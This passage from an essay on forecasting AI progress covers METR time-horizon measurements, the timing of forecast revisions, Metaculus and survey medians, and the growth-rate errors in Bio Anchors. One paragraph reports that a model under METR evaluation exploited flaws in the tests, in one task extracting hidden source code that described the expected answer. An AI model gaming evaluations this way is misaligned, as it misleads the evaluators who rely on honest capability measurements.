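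The longest tasks take less than about 30 hours, so little data constrains the upper end of a strong model's curve, and the model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made every model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

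METR then tested how much other choices mattered for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, whose corrected estimate was just under 12 hours:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
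| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row is the strangest, because a better record gives the model a shorter time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to allow for those failures. Removing them lets the curve be steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The drop in the last row comes mainly from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how far a few tasks can move the result. The adjustment for errors in task length is very uncertain because METR estimates the noise-free results by adding more noise and extrapolating backwards. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals,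 often a factor of two in each direction, already include this uncertainty.

Errors of this size have little effect on the date at which a trend reaches a given value. The difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is about three-quarters of a doubling, or a little over two months at the fastest of METR's three rates. But they can have a large effect on a growth rate fitted to a short window. Suppose a forecaster calculates a doubling time of 89 days from the first and last values in a single year. If the last value is too high by three-quarters of a doubling, the true doubling time is about 108 days, and projected growth over three years falls from 5,300-fold to about 1,100-fold. Using a shorter window therefore detects a trend break sooner but makes the estimated rate more sensitive to errors in measuring the latest model.

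The 80% time horizon should be less affected by the ceiling, since it falls at a shorter task length. Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at 50% success but on trend or slightly below it at 80%. He expected Mythos to have a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours, longer than any task in the set, so he proposed watching its 80% time horizon instead, which he expected to be about 6 hours. However, METR found that reasonable changes to the curve could double the 80% time horizon of recent models, while errors in the task lengths probably make it too short.

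In May, METR added an early version of Mythos to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In mid-August, that was still the last entry in the tracker's log. METR had started to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result therefore depended heavily on how evaluators treated these attempts (METR, 2026). Adding longer tasks would not solve this problem, because a model can cheat on those too.

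METR published a replacement in November as part of a wider set of evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown more than threefold between the tracker's May entry and the November update.

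Models did less well on open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend is therefore a more reliable guide to work that a computer can check than to work that requires judgement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research.

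### Joining an old test to a new one

A forecaster who replaces a test needs to score some models on both versions, because otherwise a difference between the tests looks like progress by the models. METR, for example, changed its tasks in January. On the old tasks, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 26-fold increase. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. Someone who compared GPT-4's old score with GPT-5's new one would get a 40-fold increase, which is wrong for both sets of tasks.

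METR reran 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. It could not easily rerun the oldest ones, so the 196-day doubling time combines old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new measurements of later models. Mixing the two matters less for the long trend than for a short one, because a one-off shift is small next to six years of growth.

The ECI replaces benchmarks more gradually. As long as enough models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, the index can continue after any one benchmark becomes too easy. But Ho and colleagues warn that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. A forecaster who uses the index must also assume that one number can represent capability even as the mix of benchmarks changes.

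### How late the revisions came

The first version of the METR paper came out about 11 months after a possible acceleration in April 2024. It mentioned that possibility but kept the seven-month doubling time as its main result. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors estimated growth since publication at about sixfold in nine months. A seven-month doubling time would have produced only 2.4-fold growth. Later that month, 21 months after the possible acceleration, METR published a table with separate doubling times since 2023 and since 2024.

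Much of this delay was the time it took to build the measures. In April 2024, METR had not published its series, and Ho and colleagues had not devised their test. Their simulations suggest that an analyst who already had a working index could detect a similar break in a few months, but would often raise false alarms too.

Even a promptly revised forecast can be too low if progress keeps speeding up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and that newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. The revision had already raised projected three-year growth in task length from 23-fold to about 200-fold.

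Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary burst of progress as permanent. *METR Time Horizons* argued that progress was fast in 2024 and 2025 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which models learn from success and failure on tasks. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of their computing power for long. The doubling time reported in November had not returned to seven months.

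The November result also gives a rough check on METR's three windows. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 from that point would have given horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours. Compared with a working week of about 40 hours, the trend since 2024 came closest, and the trend since 2019 was too low by a factor of almost three.

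This only weakly favours the recent rate. METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks, and its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so uncertainty about the starting point alone could explain the gap between the 24-hour and 49-hour predictions. The three-year projections differ far more, but nobody can score them until late 2028.

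## How often to revise a forecast

Revising a forecast more often can catch a change such as the 2024 acceleration sooner, but it also makes the forecast more likely to move because of noise. The right frequency depends on how quickly real news arrives and how noisy each revision is. A forecaster's past revisions offer some evidence on both, because a good forecast's revisions follow certain rules.

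### Unpredictable revisions

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI model will pass a certain test by December, but expects to say 70% next month. The forecaster already has a reason to think 60% is too low, and should say 70% today. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might give next time, weighted by how likely each one is:

p_t = E[p_{t+1}]

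The forecaster can still expect to revise, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. A 60% forecast might be equally likely to become 50% or 70%, or it might have a large chance of rising a little and a small chance of falling a lot.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used this idea to test fixed-date forecasts. If forecasters make full use of what they know, each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. The simplest version of the test regresses each revision r on the one before:

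r_t = a + b·r_{t−1} + error

A good forecast has a b of zero. If a forecaster closes only half the gap between the old forecast and the justified one each month, news that justifies a 20-point change produces revisions of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Each revision is half the previous one, so b is 0.5. Anyone who knows this can improve on the forecast, because the first 10-point revision implies that another 10 points will follow. A negative b means that forecasters tend to reverse their revisions, a sign of overreaction.

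Nordhaus found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. An earlier study by Nordhaus and Durlauf of about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 also found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. The pattern is consistent with forecasters disliking large, sudden changes.

The test needs many revisions. Three years of quarterly revisions to one AI milestone give only 11 pairs of consecutive revisions and a standard error for b of about 0.3, so even a forecaster who incorporates only half of the new information each quarter could pass. Clements pooled forecasts of several events to get more data. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, covered seven events with about 23 monthly forecasts each.

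The rule also applies only to probabilities and means, whereas AI forecasters usually publish median dates. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving every month and the average wait is 24 months. The median wait is then 24 × ln 2, or about 17 months. If a month passes without an arrival, both dates move a month later. If the milestone arrives that month, which has about a 1-in-24 chance, the mean moves 24 months earlier and the median only 17. On average, these effects cancel out for the mean, but the median drifts later by about 0.3 months per month. A median that keeps moving later is therefore not enough to show that forecasters are absorbing news too slowly.

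### How far a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, test the size of revisions rather than their direction. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line for a single revision from p to q:

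(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because the expected value of q is p. Adding up the revisions gives the result for the whole series.

For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, the expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in the forecast, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the answer comes all at once, the forecast jumps by 50 points, and 0.5² is 0.25. If news first moves the forecast to 30% or 70%, that adds 0.04, and the final jump adds 0.21 on average. The expected total doesn't depend on how many steps the news comes in or on whether the forecaster records the forecast weekly or quarterly.

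A forecaster who switches between 50% and 70% every month for a year makes twelve revisions of 20 points. The squares of these revisions add up to 0.48, and the final jump from 50% to the answer brings the total to 0.73, almost three times the expected 0.25. This suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because 0.25 is only an average and real news sometimes swings back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a total of about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, whatever the pattern of news. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is closer to 1.31. When they simulated a steady stream of equally reliable signals, the limit was only about 0.65. A total of 0.73 exceeds only this last limit, so whether it indicates overreaction depends on the kind of news the forecaster received.

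The test works better on many questions at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to about 593,000 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave on 291 geopolitical questions, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Volunteers who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too. Prices for sports bets on the exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, and about 1% once the researchers removed very small trades, so pooling many people's views may cancel some of the excess. A handful of AI forecasts is too few to detect a 20% excess. With the largest variance that Augenblick and Rabin's proof allows, the excess would reach two standard errors at about 500 independent questions starting at 50%.

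### Costs and benefits of frequent revision

Forecasters rarely report the same number twice, even when nothing has changed. If each report contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ, every revision adds 2σ² to expected movement, because the change includes both the old error and the new one. If σ is 3 percentage points, that is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 per revision, or about 0.09 a year for weekly revisions and 0.007 for quarterly ones. On a question that starts at 50% and resolves within a year, weekly revision adds more than a third to the movement that real news would cause.

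This noise adds σ², or 0.0009, to the expected Brier score at any update frequency, so frequent forecasts are no less accurate on any given day. The noise does harm when people act on the changes. If a funder reconsiders a grant whenever the forecast moves by more than 5 points, noise alone will trigger a review after about 24% of revisions.

Infrequent revision reduces accuracy because the forecast goes out of date. An outdated probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of its distance from the current probability, and that distance is, on average, the movement the forecaster has missed. The table assumes that the question starts at 50%, news arrives evenly until the question resolves, and each report has a 3-point error.

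| Revision interval | Added Brier score from outdated forecasts, one-year question | The same, ten-year question | Movement from noise per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.094 | 12 |
| Month | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 3 |
| Quarter | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Year | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

Moving from quarterly to monthly revision improves the Brier score on the one-year question by about 0.02 but adds two false alarms a year. On the ten-year question, the same change improves the score by only 0.002. Real news moves the ten-year forecast by just 0.025 a year, so with weekly revision almost four-fifths of the movement is noise.

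Distant forecasts need less frequent revision if news arrives evenly, but a trend break can bring several years' worth of news in a few months. Averaging several forecasters' estimates reduces the noise that frequent revision adds. With nine forecasters whose errors are independent, averaging reduces a 3-point error to 1 point, and weekly noise adds only 0.01 a year. A forecaster working alone can check the evidence often but publish only changes that are too large to be noise.

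### The habits of accurate forecasters

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how often people revised their forecasts in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions, which typically stayed open for about 81 days. Participants could revise at any time. On average, they made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 points at each revision. The researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky set of questions could not by itself create a link between habits and accuracy.

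The table splits participants at the median for each habit. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale of the earlier formula, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5.

| | Infrequent revisions | Frequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Large revisions** | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| **Small revisions** | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Frequent revision probably causes some of this advantage. Frequent revisers were no more accurate than others on their first forecast but much more accurate on their last, as one would expect if their revisions incorporated useful news. However, they also logged in more often, followed more links to news stories and knew more about politics, so someone who revised just as often without reading more might gain little.

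Small revisions are mainly a sign of a good first forecast, which needs less correction. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts got worse, by up to 4%. So telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would probably make their forecasts worse.

The closest thing to an experiment on revision frequency was an hour of training that the organisers assigned at random. It made forecasters about 8–10% more accurate. Trained forecasters revised about 15% more often, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.075), and their revisions were 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that more frequent revision accounts for 17% of the training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% interval from −2% to 35%. Because the training also taught people to use base rates and combine sources, the experiment cannot isolate the effect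 of frequency. A cleaner test would assign the revision interval at random.

The benefit also seems to shrink as people revise more. A group of 175 "superforecasters", who had ranked in the top 2% in an earlier season, made an average of about five forecasts per question. The link between frequency and accuracy was a third weaker in this group and no longer statistically significant.

These results support revising every few weeks on questions that last about three months, but they do not show that a ten-year AI forecast needs revising that often. Some of the benefit may have come from lowering probabilities as deadlines approached, since most of the questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and usually it did not. However, frequent revisers had a similar advantage on the other questions.

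### Scheduled and triggered revisions

Forecasters can revise on set dates, as the AI Futures Project does each quarter with its AI milestone forecasts, or after important events, such as a new model release. The evidence on which works better is indirect. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Forecasters may therefore revise too much at a scheduled review in a quiet month and too little after a major release.

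This could also explain an apparent conflict in the tournament results. Atanasov and colleagues found that slightly larger revisions would have made final forecasts a little more accurate, which suggests underreaction, yet total movement in the tournament was too high. Forecasters could have produced both patterns by overreacting to minor news and underreacting to major news.

Revising only after events also ignores the evidence that comes from nothing happening. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone will arrive within a year, and that in each month it has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. If it hasn't arrived after six months, the chance that it will arrive in the remaining six is only 29%. A forecaster who waits for an event before revising would still say 50%. A scheduled review would correct this even if there were no news.

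Scheduled revisions work less well when a few announcements carry most of the information. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to such fields, including drug trials. AI model releases are somewhat similar. With quarterly reviews, a forecast can stay wrong for almost three months after an important release.

A forecaster can combine scheduled reviews with triggered ones, but should set the triggers in advance and include results both above and below expectations. If only impressive models prompt a review, forecasts will tend to move towards faster progress. One option is to review the forecast whenever a new leading model's score falls outside its 80% interval. With six such models a year, a well-calibrated forecast would need about one extra review a year. Using a 95% interval would cut that to about one every three years, but the forecaster would take longer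 to notice a trend break. A model that performs about as well as expected should barely change the forecast, however much attention it gets.

### The Metaculus date for weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) covers an easier milestone than the platform's main AGI question. About 1,800 people have given forecasts, and the table shows how their median date moved.

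| Date of forecast | Median date | Months ahead | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 | |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 | 6 months earlier |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 | 2 weeks earlier |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | 6 months later |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | 8 months later |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 | 2 months later |
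| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 | 12 months earlier |

The series is too short to show whether forecasters absorb news about AI progress too slowly or overreact to it. Nordhaus's test gives a b of about 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.65. Someone applying the test in July 2026 might have concluded that forecasters were absorbing bad news too slowly, because b was about 0.5 and the last three changes had all made the date later. The next change was the largest in the table and made the date earlier.

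Much of the move to later dates also came from time passing without the milestone arriving. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months later. If the milestone had the same chance of arriving each month, the 11 months that passed would account for 11 of those 16. By the same reasoning, the median should have moved three months later between July and October 2026. It moved 12 months earlier instead, a shift of about 15 months. GPT-6 Astra came out during that period and may explain part of the shift. The median for the main AGI question also moved earlier, from February 2033 in June to November 2030 in October.

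These changes look smaller when expressed as probabilities. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 19 April 2027. Linear interpolation between the published quartiles puts that chance at about 32% on Metaculus in June 2026 and 40% in October. The squared changes add up to about 0.04, compared with an expected total of 0.25 by the time a question that starts at 50% resolves. More frequent readings would probably increase the total, but so far it gives little sign of overreaction.

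The October Metaculus forecast shows a different problem. Its lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so forecasters together put a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some may have thought an existing system already met the criteria, but others had probably not updated their forecasts for some time. If so, the median will keep moving as they update, even without further news.

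## The record of long-range forecasts of advanced AI

Most long-range forecasts of advanced AI concern dates that haven't arrived, so nobody can score them directly. Critics can instead check the growth rates behind a forecast, compare its intermediate predictions with events, and examine how forecasters later revised it. They have done this most thoroughly for Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, because Cotra calculated her forecast from inputs that other people could measure.

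### How Bio Anchors worked

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The foundation had about $20 billion and probably provided most AI safety funding, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, so its view of the date affected the whole field.

Cotra compared the compute needed to train AGI with the compute that developers would have. GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much AGI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, including one that assumed AGI would need about as much computing capacity as the human brain. She then estimated how fast three things would grow: spending on compute, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. A better algorithm does the same job with fewer FLOP, so she counted it as extra compute by multiplying physical compute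 by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute".

If AGI needs N units of effective compute, developers now have E, and the three inputs grow each year by factors of s, h and a, then

years until AGI = log(N/E) / log(s × h × a).

The full model used probability distributions instead of single numbers and let growth rates change over time. Its median fell in the early 2050s. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), gives 2053, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2050. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

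In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that kept Cotra's method for estimating how much compute AGI needs but allowed AI to speed up AI research. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate the first 20%. As AI takes over more tasks, research gets more input and algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute and allows AI to take over still more tasks. Davidson's median forecast was 2043.

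### Which growth rates were wrong

Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's estimates based on data from 2020 to 2025. The table's forecast for physical compute is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms.

| Input | Forecast growth per year | Estimated actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
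| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out a third source of physical compute, developers' tendency to train each model for longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which account for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

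These errors compound. After five years, effective compute would be about 230 times what the models implied, so the field would have made about nine years of forecast progress in five. The effect on the date depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose it needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and growth rates stay constant:

| Growth rates used | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| Both forecast rates | 22 |
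| Actual rate for physical compute only | 18 |
| Actual rate for algorithms only | 13 |
| Both actual rates | 12 |

If AGI needed only a million times as much, the same errors would move the date by five years instead of ten. This is another form of the slope error from Farmer and Lafond's formula.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much compute six models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, and found that the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for AGI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test with a clear score but couldn't yet do that for a system that didn't exist, and because AGI might need progress on several separate problems at once. She therefore assumed slower progress. The 30% a year that Alexander reports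 corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, while Epoch's estimate corresponds to less than eight. By Epoch's estimate, the halving time in her source was too long by a factor of about two, and the one she assumed was too long by a factor of about four.

According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the best improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input, and that many of them would want to change her estimate. The variation between tasks is also a reason not to treat Epoch's threefold rate as a constant.

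Davidson's update shows that a forecaster can revise a model without re-estimating it. He added a new mechanism, which brought the median ten years closer, but kept a low rate of algorithmic progress. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved another 13 years closer, to 2030.

### How much the corrected date proves

The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. Crox could replace the forecast growth rates with actual ones, but the amount of compute AGI needs is as uncertain as it was in 2020, and nobody can check it until AGI exists. If the guess for that amount is too low by a factor of a thousand, AGI would arrive about three years later at the actual growth rate, compared with more than five years later at the forecast rate. Faster growth therefore makes an error in this guess matter less, as long as the growth continues.

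Alexander's judgment that Bio Anchors was about twenty years too late also depends on other forecasts. He describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives his own median as 2034 and a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045, so he thinks Cotra's original date could still turn out to be about right. The forecast's growth rates, unlike its date, have clearly proved wrong.

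A less charitable explanation of the late date is that Cotra's environment had more or less determined it in advance. In a comment headed *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a reader of Alexander's blog suggests that if she had used the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader doesn't accuse her of doing this deliberately or claim to know which explanation is right.

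There is a little evidence against this. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy recalls that Bio Anchors was the only one of its reports whose median forecast was about 30 years away. Another report's date was much later and Davidson's was much earlier, so the foundation does not seem to have pushed its authors towards a single answer. But a range of acceptable answers could still have influenced all three reports.

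Some critics think that Cotra should not have published a date. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* thought the exercise was useful as private work, but that publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. In 2015, when asked to forecast the 2025 market for carbon-fibre composites in cars, the same person told their bosses that no useful estimate was possible. The warning about publishing is fair, because people repeat a median much more widely than its caveats. However, Crox could find the fault in Bio Anchors only because Cotra had published her inputs along with the date.

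### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey median can't be broken down this way, because respondents give dates without the growth rates behind them. AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys, asking people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The table shows the dates by which the pooled answers gave this a 50% chance, assuming that no major disruption stops scientific work. The first two dates come from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022), the third from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and the last from the Hungarian press article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

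| Survey year | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

All three changes made the date earlier, and the largest came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. This might mean that researchers were slow to respond to new developments, but three changes are too few to tell, since all three would go the same way a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to go either way. Each round also had a different set of respondents.

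Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models have also moved earlier, and they think this agreement between methods strengthens the signal. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers all watch the same AI models and can read each other's forecasts.

The wording of the question still affects the forecasts more than eight years of news. The 2022 survey gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2164, the 2023 survey by 2116 and the 2024 survey by 2098. This question is close in meaning to the one about machines that do every task better and more cheaply, since such machines could presumably do every job. Yet the 2024 answers to the two questions are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

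The forecast date also depends partly on the analyst's choices. Respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to each person's three points and then combine the distributions, and that both steps require judgement calls. A five-year shift between two surveys is therefore weaker evidence that respondents changed their minds than it looks, unless the analyst treated both surveys the same way.

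AI Impacts also took until September 2026 to publish the latest survey, whose answers it had collected in December 2024. About 10% of the people it invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. The delay and the underrepresentation probably make the survey's forecast date too late, if others have shortened their forecasts since 2024 and if company researchers expect faster progress than academics do.

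### The unsolved mathematics problem

AI may already have reached one of the distant milestones in these surveys. AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer in the December 2024 survey as about 2054. Respondents to the 2023 survey had said 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. This date therefore moved later, while the date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved earlier, to 2042. The 2024 answers put the solution of a famous mathematical problem 12 years after machines outperform humans at everything.

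In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an internal AI system's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to show that a fluid's motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which means roughly that a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the Clay institute's problem, because Lean can't check that.

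The claim has no official recognition so far. The Clay institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial. In late October, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved it but that formal validation could take several years.

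Other proofs could also meet the survey's milestone, because the question covered any comparable long-standing problem. In October OpenAI released 719 papers with solutions to at least 372 other open problems, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. Many of these problems are surely less famous than Navier–Stokes, and some of the solutions may contain errors, but at least one very likely satisfies the survey's wording.

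If the milestone has been reached, the median was 28 years too late. But a forecaster's median date leaves a 50% chance that the event happens sooner. If the chance is constant each year and the median wait is about 29 years, the chance of the event happening in the first 21 months is roughly 4%. Other forecasters did little better. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert on their panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. At a constant rate, that implies about a 6% chance in the first year. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027.

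One event that a forecaster gave a one in 15 or one in 25 chance is not enough to show that the forecaster is badly calibrated, especially when people pick it out afterwards from a survey that asked about many milestones. It does show that a distant median date is little help in judging the next two years. A university deciding in early 2025 whether to prepare its mathematics department for capable AI would have seen no urgency in a median date of 2054.

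### The LEAP panel's date for AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 60% estimate, asks its 339 members from industry, academia and policy for forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert puts an 80% chance on AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

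LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it does. A system could do most office work and still not qualify because of a few professions. Someone who waits for AI to meet this definition before acting could therefore act well after AI has changed most of the economy.

The 2050 date is also conditional, and quoting it without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they are. If half of the 80% probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, and the unconditional median is later. This calculation is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

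One of the panel's nearer forecasts raises doubts about the distant one. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would reach an 80% task time horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The time horizon was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey, so it had to double about 2.4 times. Reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would mean one doubling every 20 months, while the slowest of METR's three trends doubles in less than seven months. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power. If they instead underestimated the current rate, their date for AGI is probably too late as well, but it's unclear by how much because AGI requires many things that software tasks don't measure.

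### Early forecasts of the late 2020s

A few people named much earlier dates long before the current boom. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has predicted a date around 2028 for more than a decade. Most experts thought these dates far too early at the time, but they are now at the early end of the range that Alexander describes. This doesn't necessarily mean that Kurzweil and Legg understood something the experts missed.

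Early forecasters of advanced AI whose dates now look good may have had real skill, but people remember them partly because of those dates. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, and people don't now cite him as a successful forecaster. Suppose that 50 well-known people independently choose dates without any skill, and each has a 5% chance of landing in the correct five-year period. The chance that at least two of them do so is about 72%. Observers could then credit those people with foresight and easily forget the rest.

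Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this year's progress in AI mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, but Todd already knew the outcome when he looked for people who had predicted it, so this one success is weak evidence about Schmidt's other forecasts.

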